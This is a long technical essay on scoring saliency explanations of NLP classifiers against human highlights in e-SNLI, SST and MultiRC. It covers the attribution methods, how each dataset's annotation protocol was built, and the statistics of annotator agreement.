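# Scoring Saliency Explanations Against Human Highlights on e-SNLI, SST and MultiRC

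## Saliency explanations, human highlights and why they are compared

A saliency explanation marks the parts of an input that mattered most to a model's output. For text, it is either a score for each word or a selection of words. A human highlight consists of the words or sentences that a person marked as the reason for the correct answer. Researchers in natural-language processing often grade saliency explanations by how far they agree with human highlights. The grade is easy to compute once somebody has collected the highlights. It is harder to interpret, because people mark why an answer is right, while a saliency explanation should show why the model gave its answer.

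Much of the literature calls both saliency explanations and human highlights "rationales". *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of human explanations, uses "highlights" instead, following an earlier argument that the word "rationale" attributes human-like intent to software.

### The three tasks

In natural-language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair as entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral if the premise leaves it open. For example, the premise that a man is leaning over a pickup truck entails the hypothesis that he is touching a truck. The premise that a woman is standing behind a child on a swing is neutral about whether she is the child's mother. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) took about 570,000 such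 pairs from an existing corpus, showed crowd workers the correct labels, and had them highlight the words they considered essential to each label.

Take a contradiction from that dataset, which Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, discuss. The premise begins "A man sits on a couch beside a colorful cushion" and ends "with a pencil in his hand". The hypothesis is "The man is laying down on the couch". The pair has 24 words, and the human highlight consists of two of them, "sits" and "laying". That looks right, though it leaves something out. Sitting and lying conflict only because both sentences concern the same man on the same couch, so an annotator could have defended marking "man" and "couch" too. (Camburu and colleagues steered their workers away from words that the two sentences share.)

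Sentiment classification needs only one sentence. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, built the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST, from 11,855 sentences of film reviews. In the version that researchers use for highlights, a model has to classify each text as positive or negative. One sentence complains that a film "doesn't care about cleverness, wit or any other kind of intelligent humor". Most of the sentence is praise, but "doesn't" reverses it, so the label is negative. It is not obvious which words to highlight, because "doesn't" has no sentiment of its own and "intelligent humor" is positive. SST's highlights were constructed later from the ratings that annotators gave to separate phrases, and nobody marked the reasons for a label directly.

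The third task, reading comprehension, uses MultiRC, which Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Looking Beyond the Surface*. It pairs short passages with questions that require more than one sentence of the passage to answer. One passage describes how young mammals play, and the question is "What do human children learn by playing games and sports?" The candidate answers include "They learn to follow rules and work together", which is correct, and "hunting skills", which the passage attributes to big cats. A question can have several correct answers, so a model must judge each candidate separately. Human highlights in MultiRC consist of whole sentences. In this example, two neighbouring sentences support the correct answer, one about rules and one about working together. The inputs are also far longer than in the other datasets, averaging 322 words by Carton and colleagues'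 count, compared with 21 for e-SNLI and 19 for SST.

Work on highlights had long used different datasets and metrics, which made results hard to compare. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, put seven datasets into one format, in which every item has an input, a label and a human highlight, and published them as a benchmark with metrics and baseline models. The datasets include e-SNLI and MultiRC, and the other five cover reports of clinical trials, yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, film reviews, fact-checking and commonsense questions. SST is not in ERASER; Carton and colleagues added it to four of the ERASER datasets for their study. To fit MultiRC into the common format, DeYoung and colleagues turned each combination of passage, question and candidate answer into an item with the label True or False. All candidate answers to a question share the same highlight, however,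 so "hunting skills" has the same two highlighted sentences as the correct answer, and neither is the sentence about big cats.

### How a word gets its score

Suppose a trained classifier has labelled the couch pair a contradiction. The simplest way to score the pair's 24 words is to use attention weights. Many neural networks have a layer that combines the words' internal representations into a weighted sum, and the weights can serve as scores. But as DeYoung and colleagues note, the network has usually mixed information from different words before it applies the weights, so the representation at "couch" may already hold a good deal of information about "sits".

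Gradients avoid this by going back to the input. A network stores each word as a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, and the gradient measures how fast the output for "contradiction" changes as each number changes. That gives hundreds of values per word, but the explanation needs only one. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, tried the two most common ways of combining them, the average and the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squares). The two can give very different scores. If a word's gradient is (3, −3), its average is zero and its norm is about 4.2. However, the norm is never negative, so it cannot separate words that count for the label from words that count against it.

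Input×Gradient multiplies each gradient value by the corresponding number in the word's vector. The idea comes from linear models, where a feature's contribution to the output is its coefficient times its value. Deep networks are not linear, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows how the method can fail on the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so both the plain gradient and Input×Gradient assign x a score of zero, even though x alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

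Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from a neutral baseline x′ to the actual input x. For text the baseline can be a vector of zeros. The score of the i-th input number is

$$(x_i - x'_i) \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

where F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the tiny example the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average is one half, the distance is 2, and the score comes out at 1, which is the whole of the change. This holds in general: the scores sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline.

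*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which needs no access to the classifier's internals. LIME deletes random sets of words from the couch pair, records the classifier's output for each altered version, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to versions closer to the original. Each word's score is its coefficient in the linear model. The user sets a limit K on how many words may have a nonzero coefficient, so a LIME explanation is already a short list.

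Shapley values were devised to divide a joint cost or payoff fairly among several participants. The Shapley value of "sits" is the average change in the model's output when "sits" is added, taken over every order in which the words could be added to an empty input. For 24 words there are about 6 × 10²³ orders, so in practice people sample a few. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built their SHAP framework on this idea and proved that, within a class of additive scores, only one solution has a certain set of desirable properties.

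Sundararajan and colleagues also prove a uniqueness theorem, but from different requirements, and Integrated Gradients and the Shapley calculation can disagree. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, which are both 0 in the baseline and are 1 and 3 in the actual input. Integrated Gradients gives the first input all the credit because it alone limits the output, while the Shapley calculation gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these results "somewhat subjective". The two methods may well also divide the credit differently for the couch pair, where "sits" and "laying" conflict only in combination. If they select different words, a human highlight can exactly match at most one selection, and that match would not show which method described the classifier better.

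Sun (2026) reports in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that researchers have since adapted these families of methods to language models that generate text. Sun also notes that scoring each word separately cannot show when two words matter because of how they relate. Some newer methods therefore score pairs of words or phrases. The e-SNLI highlights do not record pairs either, only sets of words.

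Turning a list of scores into a selection usually means keeping the k highest-scoring words, which requires choosing k. For some of their tests, DeYoung and colleagues set k for each dataset to the average length of the human highlights. Suppose a method ranks "laying" first, "couch" second and "sits" third. With k = 2 it misses half the human highlight, and with k = 3 it has all of it plus one extra word. Grading the ranking itself avoids the cut-off, and some models avoid scores altogether by selecting words first and classifying from those words alone.

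Most of these methods score words for a particular label. When Atanasova and colleagues measure agreement with people, they compute the scores for the correct label. This makes sense to the extent that people highlighted reasons for that label. But when the classifier got the answer wrong, the scores being compared are for an answer it did not give.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

The literature distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what the model relied on. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, a classifier might learn to answer "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "laying", without using the premise. An explanation that marks "sits" and "laying" would convince most readers but would be wrong about this classifier. One that marks only "laying" would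 be faithful, but readers would find it incomplete.

Such a classifier is plausible. Camburu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model that received only the hypothesis still got 67% of the labels right on the corpus behind e-SNLI. Certain words help predict the label. For example, "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions.

Agreement with human highlights measures plausibility, as both Wiegreffe and Marasović and DeYoung and colleagues say. It does not establish that the model used the marked words. Testing that requires changing the input, for example by deleting those words and running the model again. The comparison measures even plausibility only indirectly, and Sun calls it a proxy. It does not involve asking readers whether they find the explanation convincing.

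### What the comparison takes for granted

Anyone who uses the score to rank explanations makes two assumptions. One is that the human highlight is a good standard. Highlights are a weaker standard than labels, although Carton and colleagues explain that it seems natural to treat them as authoritative because people also supply the labels in these datasets, and researchers treat those as authoritative. A pair of sentences normally has one correct label, but it can have several defensible highlights, and annotators also make mistakes. Carton and colleagues show a fact-checking item about an album's release date in which the highlight omits the album's title, and an item from a set of abusive comments in which the annotator marked one insult but not another.

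The highlight for the couch pair is good by human standards, but a classifier given only the words "sits" and "laying" lost nearly all confidence in its answer. Carton and colleagues attribute this to the model, which had not learned the rule that people would expect. That seems fair, but it means that a highlight can be a good reason for the label and still be a poor explanation of the classifier's behavior.

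The other assumption is that an explanation is better when it matches what people highlight. Atanasova and colleagues assume only that explanations closer to human reasoning will be easier for users to understand, and they grant that agreement with people does not necessarily mean the scores explain the model's predictions. Their assumption is reasonable as a claim about readability, but their study does not test it on users.

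An example from Ribeiro and colleagues shows a problem with treating agreement with human highlights as a measure of explanatory quality. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that for one post the classifier relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are words from the message header. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. No annotator would highlight "Posting" as a reason to think that a text is about atheism, so this explanation would score very badly against human highlights. But it was valuable because it revealed that the classifier relied on such words, which meant that the accuracy figure could not be trusted.

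Sundararajan and colleagues met the same problem with images, where an explanation can be scored by how much of it falls inside a box that a person drew around the object. The surroundings sometimes contribute to the prediction too, as a leaf can when the object is a butterfly. The researchers could think of no empirical test that would distinguish a fault in the model from a fault in the explanation method, so they turned to axioms instead. For text, a low score can likewise mean either that the classifier relied on words people would not choose or that the explanation is wrong about the classifier.

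High scores are also ambiguous, because a script could overlap with human highlights without ever running the classifier. In the couch pair, a script that marked every content word in the hypothesis that is missing from the premise would pick out "laying" and "down", which covers half of the human highlight and adds one extra word.

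## How the e-SNLI highlights were collected

Camburu and colleagues collected the e-SNLI highlights as a step towards written explanations of why a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. They had workers highlight words before writing, to improve the explanations. They released the highlights along with the written explanations, and at the end of their paper they suggested that other researchers could use the highlights to train or evaluate methods that explain a prediction by selecting words. For ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues kept the highlights and left out the written explanations.

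### Highlighting first, then writing

The sentence pairs come from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), whose premises are image captions from an older collection. According to *NILE* (2020), a study of models that generate explanations, crowd workers saw a premise and wrote a hypothesis for each of the three labels. Every pair therefore had its label before e-SNLI's workers saw it, and they had to justify that label even if they disagreed with it. Wiegreffe and Marasović warn that an explanation from someone uncertain about the label may be "at best a hypothesis and at worst a guess".

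A worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, saw the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick", the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed" and the label contradiction. The worker first had to highlight the words that seemed essential to the label. Atanasova and colleagues reproduce the highlights for this pair, "holds a stick" and "empty-handed". The worker then used those words to write an explanation: "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

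Camburu and colleagues set several conditions for the sentence. It needed at least three words and could not be a copy of the premise or the hypothesis. It had to contain at least half of the highlighted words, spelled the same way. They thought that requiring all of them would lead people to write ungrammatical sentences. The sentence also had to contain some words that the worker had not highlighted, because a correct explanation should state the link between the key words. In the example, the link is "implies using hands". Neither the premise nor the hypothesis explicitly mentions hands, so no highlight could have included this link.

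The instructions also affected which words people chose. Camburu and colleagues told workers to focus on the non-obvious elements and ignore whatever the hypothesis repeats from the premise. For entailment pairs, workers had to justify every part of the hypothesis that does not appear in the premise. For neutral and contradictory pairs, the researchers encouraged them to give all the reasons but accepted an explanation with only one.

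Most of the quality control was for the written explanations. Some workers had filled in templates such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", so the researchers searched the whole dataset for explanations that closely matched a list of templates and had the 11% they found replaced with new ones. They then graded a random sample of 1,000 explanations by hand, giving partial credit for partial answers. The error rate was 9.62% overall but 19.55% for entailment, where workers often gave only one of the points needed. These error rates don't cover the highlights, but a worker who wrote down only one of two points may well have highlighted only one too.

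A reviewer of Camburu and colleagues' submission praised the "meticulous annotation protocol" but asked how many people took part, how much they earned and what counted as an error. The published paper reports 6,325 workers with an average of 860 explanations each. Those numbers cannot both be right, since they imply about 5.4 million explanations and the dataset has about 608,000. That total would fit 6,325 workers averaging about 96 explanations each, or about 700 workers averaging 860. Wiegreffe and Marasović cite the average of 860 as an example of a small pool of annotators, which is a concern because models can learn the habits of individual annotators.

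### A different rule for each label

The interface enforced a separate highlighting rule for each label:

- For entailment, workers had to highlight at least one word in the premise.
- For contradiction, they had to highlight at least one word in the premise and one in the hypothesis.
- For neutral, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis.

Camburu and colleagues say the neutral rule was meant to stress that the relation is asymmetric and to stop workers from confusing the two sentences. The rule probably helped people write better explanations, but it causes problems when the highlights are used as a standard for saliency explanations, because a hypothesis is neutral only relative to its premise.

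In the swing example, the premise mentions a child and a woman, and the hypothesis says that "a young mother is playing with her daughter". The worker's explanation was "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother". It contains four key words, two of them from the premise, but the worker could highlight only "daughter" and "mother". If the worker highlighted both and a saliency method marks all four words, the method's precision is 0.5 and its token F1 is 0.67, even though it found exactly the key words in the explanation.

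The penalty is easy to work out in general. If q is the share of an explanation's marked words that are in the premise, then on a neutral pair

$$\text{precision} \le 1 - q \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{token F1} \le \frac{2(1-q)}{2-q}$$

Premises are also longer than hypotheses. In a sample of 1,002 e-SNLI pairs, *LITEX* (2025), a study that sorts the written explanations by type of reasoning, counts an average of 13.81 words in the premise and 7.41 in the hypothesis. An explanation that spreads its marks in proportion to length puts about 65% of them in the premise, and its F1 on neutral pairs cannot exceed about 0.52. An explanation of a classifier that ignores the premise has no such limit, so the test favors such classifiers on neutral pairs, which make up a third of the dataset.

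Evaluators can reduce this problem by comparing only hypothesis words on neutral pairs, or by reporting the three labels separately. Wiegreffe and Marasović argue that highlighting cannot justify a neutral label at all, because the highlights on those pairs were only a step towards the written explanation. They recommend against evaluating with highlights that do not support the label.

The rules also make it possible to identify neutral pairs from the position of the highlights alone, because highlights for entailment and contradiction always include a premise word and neutral highlights never do. This may help explain a result from Carton and colleagues. A classifier trained on full sentences became clearly less accurate when it received only the highlighted words, but a classifier trained on both full sentences and highlighted words alone did much better. It could have learned that an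 empty premise means neutral.

### Four levels of annotation

Studies differ in what they mean by "the e-SNLI annotations." SNLI pairs now have up to four levels of human annotation, each suited to a different kind of evaluation.

| Level | What people provided | Pairs | What it can evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Entailment, contradiction or neutral | About 570,000 | Whether the model's answer is correct |
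| Highlight | A set of words | About 570,000 | Saliency explanations |
| Written explanation | A sentence or so of free text | About 570,000 | Explanations that a model writes |
| Span pairs | A phrase from each sentence and the relation between them | 3,865 | Explanations that score pairs of words or phrases |

Atanasova et al. and DeYoung et al. use the highlights. *NILE* uses the written explanations and drops training examples whose explanation contains the whole premise or hypothesis, which leaves about 532,000 examples.

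The results for the written explanations are a reason to be cautious about scoring by overlap. Camburu and colleagues trained a model to write explanations and scored them with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a text shares with reference texts. The model scored 22.40 against two of the human explanations, almost as high as the third human explanation, which scored 22.51 against the same two. But when the researchers read the model's explanations, they found that only about 35% were correct, even among pairs it had labeled correctly. They concluded that BLEU was unreliable for this task and used human grading instead. Overlap between highlights is a different measure, but it also compares an output with what people produced and does not measure whether the explanation is right.

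*Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023), which proposes tasks based on logical proofs, calls e-SNLI the first significant step towards explainable inference but concludes that it "fails to serve as a reliable benchmark". Camburu and colleagues themselves give an example of what a set of words leaves out. If a method extracts "person", "woman", "mountain" and "outdoors", a reader cannot tell whether the model learned that a woman is a person or that a person is a woman, or whether it paired "woman" with "person" at all.

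The span pairs supply that missing information. For *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans*, Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein (2023) had three professional annotators connect phrases in the premise with phrases in the hypothesis. Their dataset, SpanEx, contains the 3,865 SNLI pairs and 3,206 fact-checking items. The annotators trained on 200 examples from each source, with two rounds of feedback, and saw the correct label, as e-SNLI's workers did.

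For each connection between two phrases, the annotators chose one of three relations: the phrases mean the same thing, they are opposites, or one is more general than the other. They marked the largest phrases with that relation, and then the smallest if those still made sense. For "Two women are running" and "Two men are walking", the large phrases include "two women" and "two men", and the small ones are the single words that conflict, such as "women" and "men".

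SpanEx also has rules for each label, but they follow from the label's meaning. A contradiction needs at least one pair of opposites. For entailment, every part of the hypothesis must match something in the premise that means the same or is more specific, as "French dinner" is more specific than "dinner". A neutral pair needs a hypothesis phrase that either is more specific than its counterpart in the premise or has no counterpart there. The swing pair meets the first condition because "mother" is more specific than "woman", and its SpanEx annotation can include "woman", which the e-SNLI rule excluded.

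*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) compares methods that score single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases on SNLI. One of its four tests is agreement with human annotation. Sun uses the same three categories. Agreement on phrase pairs is a more demanding test than agreement on single words, because a method has to find the connection as well as the words.

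### Are the highlights complete?

Researchers disagree about whether the e-SNLI highlights are complete, meaning that they mark all the evidence for the label. This matters because an explanation loses precision when it finds evidence that an incomplete highlight leaves out.

Camburu and colleagues asked workers to highlight essential words, discouraged repeated ones, and accepted a single reason for two of the three labels. Wiegreffe and Marasović conclude from this protocol that the highlights are incomplete. DeYoung and colleagues, however, list e-SNLI among the datasets whose highlights are "more or less" complete by default. Carton and colleagues also expect completeness, because the texts are short and "labelers were instructed to identify all relevant tokens", which is not quite what the workers were told. Wiegreffe and Marasović draw the more general lesson that people make mistakes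 when they judge completeness from a summary of how a dataset was made.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *A Fine-grained Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Neural NLP*, rate e-SNLI on three properties. A highlight is sufficient if people can work out the label from the marked words alone. It is compact if every marked word is necessary. It is comprehensive, or complete, if the unmarked words do not imply the label. They rate e-SNLI compact but neither sufficient nor comprehensive. (Sufficiency and comprehensiveness here are judgments about what a human reader could infer. The faithfulness measures with the same names test a model.)

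The instructions cause two separate problems. The first is that highlights are incomplete, because workers had to mark only one reason. For example, "Two women are running" conflicts with "Two men are walking" in two ways, but a worker who highlighted only "women" and "men" would have followed the instructions. The remaining words, "Two are running" and "Two are walking", still conflict. A saliency explanation that marked "running" and "walking" would give a good reason but score zero against that worker's highlights.

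Skipping repeated words mainly affects sufficiency. In the couch pair, removing "sits" and "laying" leaves no clear conflict, so the highlight is arguably complete by Wang and colleagues' definition. It is less clearly sufficient because it omits the repeated words "man" and "couch".

SpanEx gives some idea of how much this instruction leaves out. Ray Choudhury and colleagues also told their annotators to skip exact matches, but added the matches back automatically. On the SNLI test pairs, this produced 17,872 word-level connections, compared with 10,887 small-phrase connections marked by hand. Not every matching word matters to the label, but a model needs matching words to compare the sentences. When a saliency method gives weight to these words, scoring it against the e-SNLI highlights will usually count that as a mistake.

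Highlights for neutral pairs are more plainly insufficient. Wiegreffe and Marasović give an example in which the premise describes a shirtless man in white shorts and the hypothesis says that a man in white shorts is running on the sidewalk. The highlighted words are "man running on the sidewalk", all from the hypothesis. A reader could not tell from these words that the label is neutral. The pair is neutral because the premise does not mention running or a sidewalk, and annotators cannot highlight words that are absent.

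Highlights should be most complete for entailment, because workers had to account for everything new in the hypothesis. But the interface checked only that they had highlighted at least one word in the premise, and partial answers were a main reason for the 19.55% error rate in the written explanations.

There is some evidence that most pairs don't have a second, unmarked reason. Deleting the highlighted words reduced the confidence of Carton and colleagues' strongest classifier more on e-SNLI than on any of the other five datasets they tested. If most pairs had a second reason, the classifier would probably have used it more often. But this result comes from one classifier, which may never have learned to use the second reason.

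Wang and colleagues' rating seems to match the protocol better than ERASER's, so precision on e-SNLI is harder to interpret than recall. A highlighted word that an explanation misses is usually one that somebody considered essential. An extra word may be a real error, but it may also be a repeated word, a second reason or, on neutral pairs, the relevant part of the premise. Wiegreffe and Marasović advise against using incomplete highlights to score methods designed to mark all the evidence, since the explanations and highlights will differ even when both are good.

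### One annotator or three

Each of the roughly 549,000 training pairs has a highlight from one annotator, and each of the roughly 19,700 validation and test pairs has highlights from three. Having three can partly make up for incomplete highlights, depending on how one merges them. The union keeps every word that any annotator marked, while the majority keeps only words that at least two marked.

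Suppose that two annotators highlight "women" and "men" in the running example and the third highlights "running" and "walking". A saliency explanation that marks "running" and "walking" gets the following scores:

| Human standard | Words in it | Precision | Recall | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | women, men | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Union | women, men, running, walking | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Closest annotator | running, walking | 1 | 1 | 1 |

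The same explanation can therefore get the lowest possible score or the highest. If the three annotators had each picked a different reason, no word would have a majority. *LITEX* uses the closest-annotator approach for written explanations, scoring each generated explanation against the human one it most resembles. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem in their benchmark by having annotators sort the marked words into sets, each of which supports the label by itself. e-SNLI has no such sets, although its three separate highlights are a rough substitute.

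Annotators often give different reasons. In SpanEx, all three annotators marked only 831 of the small-phrase connections in SNLI pairs, while two marked 2,560 and one marked 4,046. Differences of a word or two at the edges of phrases account for some of this. When Ray Choudhury and colleagues counted connections as the same if both phrases overlapped, all three annotators had marked 1,334, but 3,073 were still marked by only one. The researchers describe the annotations as complementary, and the annotators were trained professionals, so carelessness is not the obvious explanation. *LITEX* found similar variation in e-SNLI's written explanations, which fell into more than one category of reasoning for 61% of the pairs in its sample.

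This is a reason to use the union, at least for contradictions. But the union also keeps every mistake and every superfluous word. The majority removes those, but it also removes good reasons that few annotators highlighted. A model trained on e-SNLI's highlights learns from one person's selection per pair, so testing it against the union compares its output with longer highlights than it learned to produce.

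### How well annotators agree

DeYoung and colleagues report the most widely available reliability figures, which cover 9,807 pairs with three annotators each. They compared each annotator with the majority of the three and found a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.743 and a mean token F1 of 0.799. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

The comparison inflates these figures because each annotator's own marks help form the majority. If three people each highlighted a random quarter of the words, which is about the share that people highlight in e-SNLI, any two of them would have an expected kappa of 0 and an F1 of 0.25. Each of them compared with the majority would have a kappa of about 0.43 and an F1 of about 0.54. A kappa of 0.743 therefore still shows real agreement, but the method accounts for part of it.

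One can estimate how well two annotators agree with each other from the precision (0.812) and recall (0.853) that DeYoung and colleagues report for individuals against the majority. Let a, b and c be the numbers of words that three, two and one of the annotators marked. The majority then has a + b words, an average annotator marked a + 2b/3 + c/3, and the two overlap in a + 2b/3. The reported precision and recall imply that a, b and c stand in a ratio of about 1.27 to 1 to 1.34. Two annotators share a + b/3 words on average, so their F1 is

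$$\frac{a + b/3}{a + 2b/3 + c/3} \approx \frac{1.60}{2.38} \approx 0.67$$

This estimate is approximate because it treats averages over many pairs as if they described one long text. By the same estimate, the union of three highlights has about one and a half times as many words as a single highlight, and roughly a third of its words appear in only one of the three highlights. An F1 of around 0.67 is also a more realistic estimate of how a careful human would score against the single highlight of a training pair.

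*LITEX* tested reliability by having two new annotators highlight 201 e-SNLI items again. It measured agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the number of words that both people marked divided by the number that either marked. The new annotators' IoU was 0.889 with each other, but only 0.659 and 0.712 with the original highlights. For a single pair of highlights, those values correspond to F1 scores of about 0.94, 0.79 and 0.83.

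The new annotators' agreement with each other is unsurprising, because they saw the label and the original worker's written explanation and highlighted the words that supported that explanation. They did not have to choose a reason, and the explanation repeated at least half of the words in the original highlight. Given this help, they differed from the original workers more than one might expect. The original workers may have highlighted words that they then left out of their explanations, or followed the label rules where the new annotators did not; the published description of the new task mentions no such rules. *LITEX* tested its categories on 201 explanations from 67 pairs, and if the highlighting study used the same 201, it covers only 67 different pairs.

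*Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) describes LiveNLI, a separate collection in which at least ten people annotated each of 122 pairs from MultiNLI, a corpus with more varied text than SNLI's image captions. Annotators chose one or more labels themselves, explained their choice in writing, and highlighted the relevant words. The instructions asked them to highlight words that their explanations mentioned, but the explanations mentioned only 57% of the highlighted words on average. Many people highlighted whole clauses and discussed only a few words in them. Jiang and colleagues suspect that letting people highlight by dragging contributed, because an earlier study of sentiment found better agreement when annotators had to click on each word.

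e-SNLI's requirement that the explanation reuse half of the highlighted words is therefore not a strict one. People come close to it without any enforcement, and it permits a highlight in which every second word plays no part in the explanation.

Agreement on LiveNLI's highlights was low, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.22. Alpha corrects for chance like kappa but handles any number of annotators. Even among people who had chosen the same label, it was only between 0.25 and 0.31. These numbers aren't directly comparable to ERASER's 0.743, because alpha measures the annotators' agreement with one another rather than with a majority that includes them, and because Jiang and colleagues chose most of the pairs from earlier work on label disagreement. e-SNLI's shorter sentences and stricter rules probably produce better agreement. Even within LiveNLI, people agreed more when the two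 sentences had parallel structures and differed in only a few words, as many SNLI contradictions do.

Annotators can also highlight the same words but disagree about the label. In one LiveNLI pair, the premise mentions a metaphor that a manipulator devised, and the hypothesis says that the manipulator created a simile. Three annotators highlighted the same two words, "metaphor" and "simile", so their agreement measured by token F1 is perfect. Yet one chose entailment, reasoning that all metaphors are similes, another chose contradiction because they are different figures of speech, and the third chose neutral because the manipulator could have created a simile as well.

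## Where the SST and MultiRC highlights come from

The e-SNLI workers picked out individual words as reasons for a label, whereas SST's highlights come from phrase ratings and MultiRC's are whole sentences. Researchers now use both SST and MultiRC to grade explanations that score single words, and some of the low scores result from this mismatch rather than from problems with the explanations.

### Flattening the sentiment treebank

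SST is a treebank, a collection of sentences stored as grammatical trees. Each tree divides its sentence into phrases, then smaller phrases, and finally single words. The sentence and each of its phrases and words have a sentiment label between −2 (very negative) and +2 (very positive). The labels don't show which parts account for the label of the whole sentence.

Carton and colleagues wrote a rule to turn SST's phrase-level sentiment labels into highlights and applied it to 9,620 snippets of film reviews. The rule goes down the tree level by level, comparing the strength of each phrase's sentiment with that of every phrase inside it. Strength means distance from zero, so −2 is as strong as +2. If some part of a phrase is at least as strong as the phrase itself, that part can explain the sentiment alone, and the search continues further down. If every part is weaker, the sentiment must come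 from the combination, so the rule highlights the whole phrase.

Take the snippet "very pretty but never funny". Suppose that "pretty" and "funny" have the label +1, the other three words have 0, and the larger phrases have the labels in the table. (The labels are invented for the example.)

| Phrase | Label | Comparing magnitudes | Comparing scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| very pretty but never funny | −1 | Drop: "very pretty" is stronger | Drop |
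| very pretty | +2 | Keep | Keep |
| but never funny | −2 | Drop: "never funny" is as strong | Drop |
| but | 0 | Drop | Drop |
| never funny | −2 | Keep | Drop: "funny" has a higher score |
| never | 0 | Already kept | Drop |
| funny | +1 | Already kept | Keep |

The original rule compares magnitudes and produces the highlight "very pretty" and "never funny". A single word contains no smaller phrase to compare it with, so the rule, read literally, would keep every word it reached, even "but". Carton and colleagues' published examples leave out neutral words, so the table keeps a single word only if its label is not zero. In one of those examples, a sentence about a surfing film, the highlight is "surprisingly sincere" and "awesome".

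The last column follows a later description of the rule. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) uses the same procedure but describes it as keeping a phrase when its sentiment score is greater than the scores of all its constituents. This changes little for positive phrases, but a negative phrase that contains even one neutral word fails, because the neutral word scores higher. In the example, the highlight becomes "very pretty" and "funny", which are both positive although the label is negative. The difference may be only loose wording, since Kamp and colleagues cite the original rule and may have run the original version. Their highlights cover 46% of the input, against 34.6% for Carton and colleagues, but they counted subword pieces instead of words, which could explain some of the gap. Code based on the later description may select the wrong phrases in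 negative reviews, so its output on those reviews needs checking.

The original rule is also flawed, because it ignores whether a phrase's sentiment has the same sign as the label. The snippet is negative overall, but half of its highlight is praise. A saliency explanation for the negative label that marked only "never funny" would have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and a token F1 of 0.67, even though it included everything that supports the label.

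Ties cause a different error. If "never funny" were labelled −1 instead of −2, it would be as strong as "funny" at +1, so the rule would drop the phrase, go down to the single words and keep "funny" without "never". The same error could occur in the sentence where "doesn't" reverses the praise for "intelligent humor". Its highlight includes "doesn't" only if people rated the negated phrase as more strongly negative than they rated the praise inside it as positive.

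Some sentences also have strong sentiment but no strong words. "I wanted my money back" is plainly negative, though each of its words is close to neutral. If only the whole sentence has a strong label, the rule marks all five words, and any explanation that selects fewer has lower recall.

Carton and colleagues describe the resulting highlights as complete by design because they include every phrase with strong sentiment. This is true if strong sentiment is the only kind of evidence. The highlights mostly mark words and short phrases that sound strongly positive or negative, so a script with a good dictionary of sentiment words would probably match them fairly well.

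### Highlights that people marked on SST sentences

Two research groups have since had people mark SST sentences directly, with different instructions.

Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, studied whether people from different backgrounds highlight different words. They took the 263 positive and negative SST sentences from an existing eye-tracking dataset. Through Prolific, a platform for research participants, they recruited Black, Latino and White annotators, with each group divided into people under 36 and people over 37, for six groups in all. For each of about ten sentences, an annotator chose a label (positive, negative or no sentiment) and then clicked on all the words they thought were evidence for it.

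Jakobsen and colleagues deliberately let people choose the label. Most datasets, including e-SNLI, supply the correct label and ask for reasons, but the researchers objected that explaining other people's choices is error-prone and that a fixed label may suit some groups' intuitions better than others'. They kept the "no sentiment" option, even though none of the 263 sentences is officially neutral, so that nobody had to find evidence for a feeling they did not see in the text. All six groups agreed on the label for only 152 sentences, and the researchers compared highlights only on those.

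Their instructions also treat mixed reviews differently from the flattening rule. In one example, a review calls the story "interesting" but the film "badly put together", and the instructions label it negative because the criticism outweighs the praise. An annotator who chose "negative" and then marked evidence for it would presumably leave "interesting" unmarked. The flattening rule would keep "interesting" if the word was labeled positive and no larger phrase containing it had already qualified.

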